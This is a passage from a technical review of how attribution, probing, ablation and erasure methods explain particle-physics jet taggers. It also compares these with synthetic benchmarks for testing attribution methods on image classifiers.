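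For $C_2$, the first term alone must produce a correlation. If all the angles in a jet halve, $C_2$ halves and the plain average of $\ln\Delta$ drops by 0.69. Wide jets therefore have high values of both, with no network involved. This may be why GNNExplainer gives nearly the same correlation for QCD jets in all three networks. Patel and Ganguly attribute this uniformity to the way correlation functions sum over angles, which is a property of jets and not of the networks.

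They give no results for uniform weights, random weights or an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of each correlation comes from the jets. The jets are unlikely to account for all of it, because uniform weights would give the same correlation for every method on the same jets, while the correlation between $\tau_{32}$ and $\ln k_T$ for top jets in the Particle Transformer ranges from −0.57 to +0.04 across methods. GNNShap's weights clearly affect the correlation, but it is unclear whether they affect it more than weights proportional to $k_T$ would.

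The azimuthal angle $\psi$ was meant as a negative control, but it checks the correlation procedure without testing the attribution methods. QCD radiation is nearly symmetric around the emitting branch, so $\psi$ should not help to classify jets, and most of its correlations with the observables are close to zero. The same symmetry implies that the unweighted average of $\psi$ should not correlate with $\tau_{21}$ either, so uniform weights would also pass this control.

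It also doesn't always pass. For top jets above 800 GeV in the Particle Transformer, the correlation of $\psi$ reaches 0.40 with $C_2$ for GNNShap and 0.45 with $C_3$ for GradCAM. A small sample could explain such values, but the other correlations for these jets would then be just as uncertain.

Two methods can also easily appear to agree on a jet's average $\psi$, because both average the angles of the same splittings. For Higgs jets above 800 GeV in ParticleNet, the averages from GNNShap and GradCAM had a correlation of 0.92, even though $\psi$ carries no information about a jet's class.

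### Why no method came out best

For top jets, GNNShap gave the strongest correlations with $\tau_{32}$ in LundNet and the Particle Transformer, and GradCAM did in ParticleNet. For Higgs jets in LundNet, GNNExplainer gave the strongest correlations with $\tau_{21}$, at 0.41 for $\ln z$ and 0.38 for $\ln\Delta$ in the lower $p_T$ range. Patel and Ganguly suggest that link-based scores suit networks with meaningful links, while an activation-based method suits ParticleNet because it rebuilds its links in every layer. They recommend using several methods on any tagger.

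The recommendation is sensible, but the ranking assumes rather than tests that the method with the highest correlation describes the network best. If ParticleNet does not rely on $\tau_{32}$, a method that correctly shows this will correlate poorly with $\tau_{32}$ and rank below one that merely highlights hard splittings. The same objection applies to the paper's claim that transformers represent the observables more directly than graph networks, which is also based on the size of the correlations.

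Patel and Ganguly list five limitations. The most important here is that a strong correlation with $\tau_{32}$ does not prove that the network computes it, since the network "may use a correlated but functionally distinct discriminant". They also note that linear correlations can miss more complicated relationships, that the truth masks become ambiguous once quarks turn into hadrons, that GradCAM's weights on soft radiation are hard to check against theory, and that all the jets come from a single simulation. Their next step would be to compare Pythia with Herwig.

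They nevertheless conclude that all three networks have rediscovered the standard observables. The second limitation alone rules out a claim that strong. Ganguly's later paper with Rai starts from the related complaint that attribution identifies which inputs matter but not how the network combines them.

### Tracks from b hadrons in an ATLAS tagger

For the GN2 tagger from ATLAS, the other large general-purpose experiment at the LHC, the expected answer is a specific set of particles. GN2 classifies jets by whether they contain a b hadron (a particle with a bottom quark), a c hadron (one with a charm quark), a tau lepton or none of these. A b hadron typically flies a few millimetres or more before it decays, so the tracks of its decay products tend to miss the collision point. The distance by which a track misses that point is called its impact parameter. The simulation records which particle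 produced each track.

In *Explaining Jet Flavour Taggers with Integrated Gradients*, DeGraw (2024) compared attributions for GN2 with these recorded origins. The baseline was an input for which the network gives the four classes nearly equal probabilities, which avoids the problems of a zero baseline. DeGraw divided the scores by their sum so that they add up to 1 in every jet, and added the scores of each track's features to get one score per track.

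One b jet shows both the success of the comparison and its difficulty:

| Origin of the tracks | Scores |
|---|---|
| Decay of the b hadron | 0.70, 0.60 |
| Decay of a c hadron that the b hadron produced | 0.19, −0.06, −0.37 |
| The collision itself | 0.03, 0.00, −0.03 |
| Features of the jet as a whole | −0.06 |

The two tracks from the b hadron rank highest, and those from the collision point get scores near zero. But the most negative score also belongs to a track from the b hadron's decay chain. A truth mask that includes all such tracks would count this as an error, although the network may have treated the track as evidence against a b jet.

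Across many jets, tracks with large impact parameters relative to their uncertainty pushed the output towards "b" in b jets and away from "light" in light jets. At very large impact parameters, the scores changed sign, becoming negative in b jets and positive in light jets. DeGraw's explanation is that these tracks come from other secondary interactions and decays, which can miss the collision point by even more. A rule that only favoured displaced tracks would not show this reversal, so the attributions match the physics in some detail here.

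Two features of the comparison make agreement more likely, though. DeGraw included only jets that the network had classified correctly. *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) also reports that GN2 was trained to predict each track's origin and to recognise tracks that start at the same point, as well as to classify jets. GN2 correctly identifies 84% of the tracks from b hadrons and their decay products. Because it learned partly from the recorded origins, agreement with them is weaker evidence than it would be for a tagger trained only on jet labels.

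This does not guarantee the agreement, because the part of the network that classifies the jet could in principle ignore the origins. The ATLAS Collaboration also trained versions without the two extra tasks, and their rejection of c jets and light jets was up to 30% lower. Computing integrated gradients for those versions would show whether the attributions still favour tracks from b hadrons when the network has not been trained on track origins. Repeating the test on GN3, the successor to GN2, would have to cover neutral particles as well as tracks, since GN3 takes both as input according to *Proceedings of "Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation"* (2026).

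## Which observables does a tagger use, judged by tests other than attribution?

Training a tagger doesn't reveal which observables it uses, so researchers have to measure this by other means before they can grade an attribution. Physicists have tried finding known observables that reproduce the tagger's decisions, looking for observables inside the network and switching parts of it off, and erasing observables from its internal representations. These measurements have their own errors, and correlated observables complicate them as they complicate attribution.

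### Observables that make the same decisions

In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) looked for the information that a convolutional network (CNN) uses to separate W jets from QCD jets and that six standard observables lack. The CNN, which received jet images, reached an AUC of 0.9531. A second network, which received only the six observables (the mass, $\tau_{21}$, and $C_2$ and $D_2$ with two exponents each), scored slightly lower, at 0.9504.

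Comparing AUCs cannot answer this, because two taggers can make equally many mistakes on different jets. Faucett and colleagues compare individual decisions instead. Two taggers $f$ and $g$ agree on a pair of jets, one signal and one background, if both give the higher score to the same jet. The average decision ordering (ADO) is the fraction of pairs on which they agree:

$$\mathrm{ADO}[f,g]=\int dx\,dx'\;p_{\mathrm{sig}}(x)\,p_{\mathrm{bkg}}(x')\;\Theta\big[(f(x)-f(x'))(g(x)-g(x'))\big].$$

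Here $p_{\mathrm{sig}}$ and $p_{\mathrm{bkg}}$ are the distributions of signal and background jets, and $\Theta$ is 1 if the product in the brackets is positive and 0 if it is negative. An ADO of 1 means the taggers order every pair the same way, and an ADO of ½ means their orderings are unrelated.

The CNN and the six-observable network have an ADO of 0.971, so they disagree on 2.9% of pairs. Together with the two AUCs, this implies that on about 1.6% of all pairs the CNN is right and the other network is wrong, and on about 1.3% the reverse is true. The networks differ far more than the AUC gap of 0.27 percentage points suggests.

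The search for a missing observable works on these disagreements:

1. Collect pairs of jets that the CNN and the network of observables order differently.
2. From a list of 7,545 energy flow polynomials, pick the one that agrees with the CNN most often on those pairs.
3. Train a new network with this polynomial as an extra input, and repeat if necessary.

The list includes variants in which the energy shares and distances enter with other powers. Only those with the first power of the energy shares are infrared and collinear safe. The search picked an unsafe one,

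$$\sum_{a,b,c,d} z_a^2z_b^2z_c^2z_d^2\,\sqrt{\theta_{ab}\,\theta_{bc}\,\theta_{ac}\,\theta_{ad}}.$$

The observable's graph is a triangle with a tail, so it is zero unless the jet has at least three separate directions. It uses squared energy shares, which give hard particles more weight. Alone, it has an AUC of only 0.803, but adding it as a seventh input raised the AUC to 0.9528, which matches the CNN within the uncertainties. Physicists had overlooked this kind of observable. The only quantity with squared energy shares they had studied much was $p_TD$, which contains no angles and ranked 5,610th on the list.

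Guiding the search with the CNN made more sense than guiding it with the true labels. When Faucett and colleagues used the labels to build up a tagger starting from just the mass and $p_T$, the AUC stopped improving at 0.951. Some QCD jets look more like W jets than some real W jets do, so the labels keep directing the search to pairs that even the best possible classifier gets wrong.

It is unclear whether the CNN computes the new observable. Adding it left the ADO at 0.971, so the network of observables now made about as many mistakes as the CNN, but its decisions agreed with the CNN's no more often than before. Using the number of constituents, a much simpler quantity, as the seventh input instead gave almost as good an AUC, 0.9525. Faucett and colleagues suspect that the new observable improves the description of W jets, that the number of constituents improves the description of the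 quark and gluon background, and that the two have a similar effect on the decisions.

When guided by the CNN, the search that started from the mass and $p_T$ found another solution, which reached an AUC of 0.9528 and an ADO of 0.974 with seven polynomials. None of the seven is of the three-colour type that $C_2$ and $D_2$ use. If such different lists match the CNN about equally well, a match cannot show which of them the CNN computes. Gambhir and colleagues note that a fast black-box substitute for a physics simulation can be useful however it works, as long as it reproduces the simulation's results. A readable substitute for a black box can likewise reproduce its results by a different method.

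Faucett and colleagues take the remaining disagreement as a sign of missing information. Some of it may come from training, since even a network given the mass, $p_T$ and 486 polynomials had an ADO of only 0.978 with the CNN, despite having a slightly higher AUC than the CNN. Training the same CNN twice and comparing the two copies would show how much disagreement to expect from training alone.

### Switching off attention heads

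Rai and Ganguly ablated attention heads in their small Particle Transformer to learn how it computes its output. They set a head's output to zero and ran the network without retraining it. With only six of its 16 heads working, the network had an AUC of 0.953, compared with 0.979 for the full network.

The ratio of these two AUCs, 97.3%, overstates how well the six heads perform, because random guessing would score 51% by this measure. The share of wrongly ordered pairs more than doubles, from 2.1% to 4.7%. The 200 random sets of six heads had a mean AUC of 0.869, but eight of them did at least as well as the chosen set, which puts the chosen set at the 96th percentile.

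Rai and Ganguly attribute this partly to redundancy between heads, citing the effects of switching off heads in pairs. But in the four pairs whose heads share a layer, their code probably switched off only one head. For one such pair, in the first layer, they report that switching off both heads lowered the network's log-odds for top jets by 0.732. Their reported sums imply that switching off one of these heads alone lowers the log-odds by 1.51 and the other by 0.73, so the joint effect equals that of the second head alone. In all four pairs, the joint effect matches that of a single head to within rounding, which is unlikely to result from real redundancy. If the test of the six heads used the same code, its 97.3% would need checking too.

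Ablation also measures how much a trained network depends on a piece of information, which can be far more than the task requires. Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Attention Sparse in Particle Transformer?*, disabled the part of the full-size Particle Transformer that processes the pair quantities. Its contribution to the attention scores is often 10,000 times smaller than that of the ordinary term, yet without it the accuracy on JetClass fell from 0.861 to 0.405. A version that Qu and colleagues trained without this part from the start reached 0.849, so the task hardly requires it. The small term matters to the trained network because it decides which particle receives the most attention when scores are nearly tied. It changed the top particle in only 3.6% of cases, but 85% of particles had at least one such change somewhere in the network.

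Ablation can also change a network's behavior in ways that have little to do with missing information. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, studied L-GATr, a top tagger built to respect the symmetry of special relativity. It stores scalars, which are the same for every observer, separately from vectors and other geometric quantities. Setting the vector-like part to zero lowered the AUC by 0.22, 0.24 and 0.81 in three trainings of the same network. The last drop leaves an AUC of about 0.18, which means the network ranked most pairs of top and background jets in the wrong order. Losing information alone would have left the AUC near 0.5, the value for random guessing.

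### Reading observables with linear probes

A linear probe tests whether a network's internal numbers contain an observable. Rai and Ganguly averaged these numbers over each jet's particles and fitted a weighted sum of the averages to predict the observable. $R^2$ is the fraction of the observable's variation that the probe predicts on new jets. The table gives the highest $R^2$ across layers.

| Observable ($\beta=1$) | Prongs it is meant to find | Highest $R^2$ |
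|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | – | 0.972 |
| $C_2$ | 2 | 0.945 |
| $D_2$ | 2 | 0.845 |
| $N_3$ | 3 | 0.804 |
| $C_3$ | 3 | 0.672 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 2 | 0.672 |
| $\tau_{32}$ | 3 | 0.581 |

Although top jets have three prongs, $N_3$ and $\tau_{32}$ do not rank highest in the table. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network instead does the easier task of finding the two prongs of the W boson inside the top jet. They also conclude that it represents jets more in terms of energy correlation functions than in terms of N-subjettiness.

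Mass could explain part of the ranking, because the probe reads it almost perfectly and some observables follow it closely. Mass alone accounts for 59% of the variation in $D_2$, but only 26% of that in $\tau_{32}$. To correct for this, Rai and Ganguly fitted each of these two observables with a cubic polynomial in the mass $m$,

$$O_{\mathrm{rest}}=O-(a_0+a_1m+a_2m^2+a_3m^3),$$

and probed what was left. On a larger sample than the table's, the score for $D_2$ fell from 0.903 to 0.807 and the score for $\tau_{32}$ from 0.660 to 0.531. The gap between them grew slightly, so mass does not explain it.

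The mass correction gives less support to the claim about two prongs, because $D_2$ and $\tau_{32}$ differ in both the number of prongs and the family they belong to, and either difference could produce the gap. Comparing $C_2$ with $N_3$ would avoid this problem, but Rai and Ganguly did not correct those two for mass.

The low score for $\tau_{32}$ may also reflect the limits of linear probes more than what the network encodes. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar could read $\tau_1$, $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ from five top taggers with $R^2$ between roughly 0.77 and 0.97, but they could read the ratios $\tau_{21}$ and $\tau_{32}$ much less well. A network could store $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ separately and compare them later, but a linear probe cannot divide one by the other. Probing $\ln\tau_{32}$ would be fairer, since the logarithm turns the ratio into a difference. But division cannot be the whole explanation,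 because $C_2$ and $D_2$ are also ratios.

Rai and Ganguly did not probe an untrained Particle Transformer. A probe of even an untrained copy might score well for $C_2$, because the model's inputs include pair quantities close to the terms of $e_2$.

Rai and Ganguly's analysis of attention also fits poorly with the two-prong reading. For each head, they correlated the attention between two particles with the pair's contribution to the two-point and three-point functions, and compared top jets with QCD jets. In four of the six heads, the difference between the classes was larger for the three-point function. They suggest that the network uses three-particle patterns to allocate attention but stores mostly two-prong information. This is possible, but they did not test it.

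Even a perfect probe score would not show that the network uses the information the probe recovers. L-GATr is an unusually clear example because its last step uses only the scalar part of the final layer, so the vector-like part of that layer cannot affect the output. Yet a probe on quantities computed from the vector-like part alone separates top from QCD jets with an AUC of at least 0.982, close to the tagger's own 0.987.

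### Erasing observables

Erasure removes what a probe could read and then lets the network finish its calculation. Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, applied it to a public Particle Transformer trained on the ten classes of JetClass with kinematic inputs only, meaning momenta, energies and directions. It classifies 74.6% of jets correctly. Near its output, it summarises each jet in a vector $x$ of 128 numbers. Their method, called LEACE, changes this vector as little as possible while making it uncorrelated with an observable $Z$:

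$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector. The matrix $W$ rescales the vector so that all directions vary equally and independently, $P$ selects the directions that correlate with $Z$, and $W^+$ undoes the rescaling. After the erasure, no linear probe can predict $Z$ better than a constant can, at least on the jets used for the fit. For most single observables, Neeraj and Sarkar erased which of 20 bins the value fell in, so that a linear probe also could not pick out a range such as the region around the W boson mass.

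Removing directions does some damage whatever they represent. Neeraj and Sarkar therefore repeated each erasure with 999 random subspaces of the same size:

| Erased from the jet vector | Loss of accuracy | Average loss for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|
| All known observables | 0.333 | 0.047 |
| 101 energy flow polynomials | 0.252 | 0.028 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 0.170 | 0.054 |
| Number of constituents | 0.144 | 0.053 |
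| $\tau_{32}$ | 0.123 | 0.054 |
| Jet mass (incomplete) | 0.268 | 0.053 |
| Jet's azimuthal angle (control) | 0.063 | 0.053 |
| True class (control) | 0.652 | 0.022 |

Erasing the polynomials and seven other observables together left an accuracy of 0.413, compared with 0.699 after erasing random subspaces. Erasing the true class reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The azimuthal angle is a negative control, because rotating a jet around the beam does not change the network's inputs. Neeraj and Sarkar draw no conclusion from erasing the mass, because a new probe could still recover some information about it afterwards.

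They also tried the method on the particles in an earlier layer. Erasing the azimuthal angle there reduced performance by 0.070, more than any of the 999 random erasures did, although the network cannot use this angle. They could not find the cause and, following rules fixed in advance, discarded every erasure result from that layer.

The comparison with random subspaces does not correct for correlations between observables. Suppose the jet vector held a single number, the mass, and the network used nothing else. If $\tau_{21}$ had even a modest correlation with the mass, removing that correlation would require deleting the number. Accuracy would collapse, and $\tau_{21}$ would look indispensable even though the network never computed it. The real vector has 128 numbers, so the effect is milder, but the losses still overlap. The losses from erasing the polynomials, $\tau_{21}$, $\tau_{32}$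 and the number of constituents add up to 0.689, which is more than the loss from erasing the class itself.

An observable that separates the classes is correlated with the directions that encode the class, so erasing it will tend to lower accuracy whether or not the network uses it. Erasing random subspaces or the azimuthal angle cannot test for this effect, because neither separates the classes. Erasing track displacement could test for it, because displacement separates the classes but was never an input to this network. If erasing displacement from the jet vector also lowered accuracy substantially, the accuracy losses in the table would be weak evidence that the network uses the erased observables.

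The result for all known observables together is easier to interpret because it does not depend on how credit is divided among them. The remaining accuracy of 0.413 is well above the chance level of 0.10, but it does not prove that the network has discovered new physics, because linear erasure leaves nonlinear functions of the known observables intact. Neeraj and Sarkar also trained a separate network on these 108 observables alone, and it reached an accuracy of 0.600. The gap of 0.146 to the Particle Transformer may overstate how much information the known observables lack, because the separate network's accuracy was still rising with more training jets.

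### Why no single feature passed

Neeraj and Sarkar also used sparse autoencoders to look for individual features inside the network. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions (1,024 or 4,096 in this study) and describes each particle's 128 internal numbers as a sum of a few of them (8 to 32). Ideally, each direction, or feature, stands for one recognisable thing. Neeraj and Sarkar required that removing a feature change the output, that the feature follow a known observable, and that it reappear when they trained the autoencoder again from a different starting point.

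The first version of the removal test compared each feature with 19 random directions. A test at the 5% level should pass about 5% of features that have no special effect, but this one passed between 9% and 63% of ordinary features. The random directions were too weak a comparison because, near the output, almost all the variation lies in about 17 of 128 dimensions. A random direction has on average only 13% of its squared length in those 17, so removing it barely changes the information the classifier uses.

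They replaced this null with two stricter ones, and a feature now had to beat both. The first uses random directions drawn to match the spread of the activations. The second uses features from an autoencoder trained on activations shuffled so that each of the 128 numbers keeps its distribution but loses its relation to the others. Before applying the new test to the real features, they tried it on control features, and about 1% or less passed.

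In the last particle layer, 7.5% of the real features passed the new removal test, compared with 0.4% for shuffled activations and 0.3% for an untrained network, so training does produce features that matter. Of 12,211 features, 259 passed both the removal test and the test for a known observable, and 37 of those also reappeared in another training run. After correcting for testing thousands of features at once, none passed all three tests, whereas 58 would have with the first null.

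Groups of features gave firmer results. Removing all the features that follow jet mass lowered the accuracy by 0.04 to 0.09 in all nine autoencoders, while removing random groups of the same size and similar strength lowered it by at most 0.017 on average. Neeraj and Sarkar did not count a group that follows $\tau_1$, which lowered the accuracy by 0.036, because it carried twice the energy of its random counterparts. The groups for mass had similar effects in every training run but shared few individual features. The network apparently spreads mass over a subspace that each autoencoder divides differently.

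### The network's version of jet mass

Neeraj and Sarkar tested whether a network computes the mass when a probe can read it from the jet vector. They split the hardest particle of each jet into two exactly parallel halves, which adds a constituent but leaves the real mass unchanged and should not change any other safe observable.

Each response is the average change divided by the quantity's normal spread from jet to jet. The actual mass changed by 0.00014, which is numerical noise. The mass that a linear probe reads from the network changed by 0.066, the same as the number of constituents. The readouts of the energy flow polynomials, $\tau_{21}$, and $\tau_{32}$ changed even more. The split also changed the predicted class of 7.3% of jets. A version of the network with particle types and track displacements as extra inputs had the same weakness, though only 2.6% of its predictions changed.

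Neeraj and Sarkar conclude that the network uses safe information but does not store it safely. The changed predictions show directly that its output is unsafe, but the readouts have another possible explanation. The probes learned from ordinary jets, where mass and the number of constituents are correlated, so a probe may use directions that encode that number simply because they improve its predictions. Fitting the probes on split jets as well would show whether the network also contains a safer version of the mass.

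Adding a particle with a hundred-thousandth of the jet's energy changed 11.3% of predictions, but only 0.4% in the version with extra inputs. The 11.3% figure is weaker evidence because such a particle is near the limit of what the network's inputs can represent.

### Particle masses hidden in the inputs

Some features responded to muons, although this network receives no particle types as input. These features might have been responding to hard, isolated particles in general, so Neeraj and Sarkar compared muons with other particles of similar momentum rank and isolation. In the last particle layer, 94 of 112 such features still responded at least three times as often to muons as to any other type.

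The explanation they propose is a leak in the data. The simulated energies in JetClass include each particle's rest mass, which is 0.106 GeV for muons, 0.140 for pions, 0.494 for kaons and 0.938 for protons. Electrons, photons and neutral hadrons count as massless. A network that receives both energy $E$ and transverse momentum can compare them:

$$\ln E-\ln p_T=\frac12\ln\Big(\cosh^2\eta+\frac{m^2}{p_T^2}\Big).$$

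The pseudorapidity $\eta$, which is almost the same as rapidity for light particles, varies little within a jet, and the network receives the differences as input. The remaining variation depends on the mass $m$. For a particle with a $p_T$ of 1 GeV and $\eta=0$, the right-hand side is 0.006 for a muon, 0.010 for a pion and 0.109 for a kaon.

Neeraj and Sarkar then recalculated the energies with other masses and left the momenta unchanged. Making every particle massless lowered the accuracy by 0.106. Making only the muons massless lowered it by 0.016, and giving kaons and protons the pion's mass lowered it by 0.022. The last two changes reduced accuracy most for Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks, whose jets often contain muons and kaons. In the version that receives particle types directly, removing all masses lowered accuracy by only 0.018.

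These jets are unlike the training data, so the losses measure how much this network depends on the masses, not how well a network trained without them would do. Shuffling the masses among a jet's particles caused a larger loss (0.115) than removing them. Legge and colleagues had found that the same kinematic network attends to the electron or muon in top decays. They took this as evidence that it had learned jet substructure, but for muons it may simply have used the leaked mass.

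### What a correct attribution would have to show

For the kinematic Particle Transformer, a correct attribution must give some credit to the particle masses, and that credit could look like a mistake. If the network identified a muon with a $p_T$ of 1 GeV only by comparing $\ln E$ with $\ln p_T$, it would need a slope of about 180 for the difference of 0.006 to change its output by 1. The plain gradient would then show two large scores of opposite sign for nearly identical inputs. Correlated inputs can produce the same pattern when a network extrapolates badly to impossible jets. Here the pattern could be correct, and setting the muon's mass to zero would show how much the output depends on it. The network can also get the mass from its pair quantities, which would make the slopes smaller.

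A correct attribution also has to change when the network's output does. For the collinear-safe function $e_2$, splitting a particle into parallel halves does not change the output, and Shapley values with a zero baseline divide that particle's score between the halves. For the Particle Transformer, if the split changes the output, the total of any scores that add up to the output must change too. Rejecting an attribution method because its scores are not collinear safe would therefore mean faulting it for a property of the network.

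The evidence about observables sets looser requirements for attribution methods. If a method scores directions in the jet vector, the directions that carry the known observables should together get far more credit than random directions. The erasures cannot show whether $\tau_{32}$ should rank above or below the number of constituents, because they cannot separate correlated observables. The seven observables that match the CNN of Faucett and colleagues are also not a definitive list of what that CNN uses, because the number of constituents could replace the seventh.

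It is not even settled which particles belong in the truth mask for Rai and Ganguly's top tagger. If the network mainly detects the W boson, a mask with all three prongs would give a correct attribution too low a score. A more direct test than probing would be to remove the bottom quark's prong, then each of the W's prongs, and compare the changes in the output. The control would be to remove equally energetic particles elsewhere in the jet.

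## What replaces the known observables in image models?

Physicists can debate which particles belong in a top tagger's truth mask because the simulator records the particles' origins. Photographs have no such record and lack most of the other properties that make jets useful for testing attribution methods.

| What tests on jets rely on | In jets | In natural photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A nearly complete set of formulas | Energy flow polynomials approximate any safe observable | No counterpart for fur, beaks or wheels |
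| A record of origins | The simulator links particles to the decay | None, though people can outline objects afterwards |
| Symmetries that supply negative controls | Rotating a jet around the beam does not change its type | Approximate at best |
| A theory of how informative a quantity is | For example, the AUC of 9/13 for quark and gluon jets | None, only measurements on labelled photographs |

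The lack of formulas is the hardest to make up for. Polynomials in the pixel values could in principle approximate whatever an image network computes. But a 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 input values and more than 11 billion pairwise products, and hardly any of these products mean anything to a person. The symmetries are also less reliable. Mirroring a photo of a dog doesn't change what it shows, but mirroring lettering changes the text, and a shift in hue can make one bird species look like another.

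In image models, people often use an object's outline in place of known observables. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares 13 attribution methods on eight networks, using 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset with hand-drawn object masks. One of its five measures is how well the attribution falls on the object. This measures agreement with the mask, but the network may have used something else in the image. If a bird species appears only in front of trees, a classifier can use the trees. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises a baseball bat by the player and the glove. An attribution that correctly highlighted the glove would get a low score because the glove is outside the bat's mask.

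Researchers have therefore built images in which they control the evidence. The best-known designs date from 2019 to 2023, and newer benchmarks build on them.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, controlled whether a feature matters more to one network than to another, without trying to determine its absolute importance. For their benchmark, BAM, they cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

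Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. A sound attribution method should therefore assign the objects much more importance in the object network than in the scene network. This difference was among the largest for GradCAM and for TCAV, which measures how sensitive a network is to a concept defined by example images. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, produced much the same attributions for both networks.

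Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks, with dogs pasted into one kind of scene for the first network, two for the second, and so on. Removing the dog from bamboo-forest images lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when six or fewer kinds of scene had dogs, but by at most two points when more did. The design alone would suggest a gradual decline in the dog's importance, because a dog helps less to identify a scene as more kinds of scene contain one. Grading attributions against that expected decline, without measuring the importance, would have meant using the wrong curve.

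Another test in BAM adds a patch that looks like a dog, adjusted until the network's output hardly changes. In over 80% of images, most methods scored this region much higher than before, which Yang and Kim count as a false positive. But the output can also stay the same because the effects of the patch's pixels cancel out. Suppose a network adds two pixel values, and the patch changes them from 0 and 0 to 1 and −1. The output stays at zero, and gradient times input correctly gives scores of 1 and −1. Yang and Kim keep only positive scores, so the region's score rises and the test counts a correct attribution as a false positive.

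### Rules about letters and boxes

Kim and colleagues built the SMERF benchmark to test more complicated reasoning than detecting one object. It uses black images of 64 by 64 pixels that can contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The labels follow one of seven rules. In the simplest, the label is 1 if the large box is present. A harder rule requires both boxes, and in the hardest rules, one object determines which of the others affects the label.

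The objects can be combined into 12 kinds of image, many of which differ in a single object. Kim and colleagues checked that each network was almost always right on new images of every kind its rule covers. This is better evidence that the network follows its rule than high accuracy on a mixed test set, because a network that followed a different rule would fail on at least one kind. They counted an attribution as successful if more than half of it fell on the objects the rule uses.

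Under the simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, but some, including plain gradients and guided backpropagation, did not. The share on the right object was lower in images with more objects, even though the rule stayed the same. Under the complex rules, almost every method failed on some kind of image. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network followed.

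Some of these failures may come from how SMERF defines a correct attribution. Under the rule "if the small box is present, answer 1 only if the large box is too; otherwise answer 1 for B and 0 for A", changing the letter has no effect in an image with both boxes and a B, so SMERF's correct attribution gives all the credit to the boxes. With an image of a lone A as the baseline, the exact Shapley values are ½ for the large box, ½ for the letter and 0 for the small box. The letter gets credit because it decides the answer whenever the small box is missing, and Shapley values average over those cases too. Even exact Shapley values would therefore miss the threshold.

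This excuse does not apply to the rule that requires both boxes, because the letter never matters under that rule. Even so, only LRP with the epsilon rule assigned more than half of its credit to the boxes in every kind of image that contained both boxes and a letter.

### Labels that force a network to use a feature

A network that could succeed without a planted feature may ignore it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, closed off the alternatives by corrupting the labels. They started with photographs of two similar bird species and kept each label with probability $r$, flipping it otherwise. A network that looks only at the original photograph can then expect an accuracy of at most

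$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

They then altered the photographs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image labelled 1. With $r=0.5$, the bird gives no information about the label, but the watermark predicts it perfectly. A network that scores 95% on 200 test photographs must be using the watermark, since the probability of doing that well by guessing is below $10^{-43}$.

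Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way, with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, dimming, noise and shifts in hue. About 70 exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the region that the alteration can affect. The same applies to unaltered images, because a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other class.

None of the five attribution methods consistently came close. The best, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, put 69% of its attribution inside a region that covered 40% of the image on average, where a map of random scores would put 40%. The methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Attribution on particles has a similar limitation, because it cannot assign scores to the radiation that a quark jet lacks.

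The expected answer is slightly less certain than the network's reliance on the alteration. Pixels outside the region carry no information about the label on their own, but they can help when combined with pixels inside it. For example, a network can detect that the centre of a photograph has been dimmed by comparing it with the edges, and a correct attribution would then give the edges some credit. This is a less plausible explanation for credit outside a watermark in black and white lettering, which a network can recognise without much context.

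Zhou and colleagues also raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1, which made the birds informative again. They calculated the altered region's Shapley value for accuracy. For a perfect network, this must be at least $1.5-r$ of the total, or 70% when 80% of labels are kept. The credit from the Shapley method fell as $r$ rose for watermarks. No method showed this trend for the other alterations, so the attributions did not reflect how much the network needed the planted feature.

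### Networks with hand-set weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, removed the remaining doubt by designing the network as well as the data. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small conventional image network. It receives an image with patches of several colours and reports which colour covers the most pixels. To detect a colour with the values $(R,G,B)$ at a pixel with the values $(r,g,b)$, it computes

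$$C(r,g,b)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r)+I_G(g)+I_B(b)-2\big),$$

where each $I$ is 1 if its value matches exactly and 0 otherwise. $C$ is 1 if all three match, and 0 in every other case. Later layers add up the matches for each colour. Every pixel in a patch therefore counts, and all pixels of one colour count equally. Pixels of the chosen colour raise its probability and pixels of the other patches lower it.

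*XAI-Units* (2025) also supports this approach, arguing that answers derived from synthetic data can be trusted only when researchers pair the data with handcrafted models.

Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSHAP, another approximation of Shapley values, located the relevant pixels but often got the sign of their contribution wrong. Integrated gradients passed their test when the baseline was the background's exact colour, (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0), although a viewer would hardly notice the difference.

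They then used the network to test the scores that researchers usually use to judge attributions on real photographs. Insertion adds pixels in order of attribution and records how quickly the output recovers. Deletion removes them in the same order. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of $N$ pixels and checks whether the change in the output matches the sum of their attributions. Each score ranks the attribution methods, and Zhang and colleagues compared these rankings with the ranking from the designed answer. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

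| Score | Network that reacts unpredictably to new colours | Network that ignores new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

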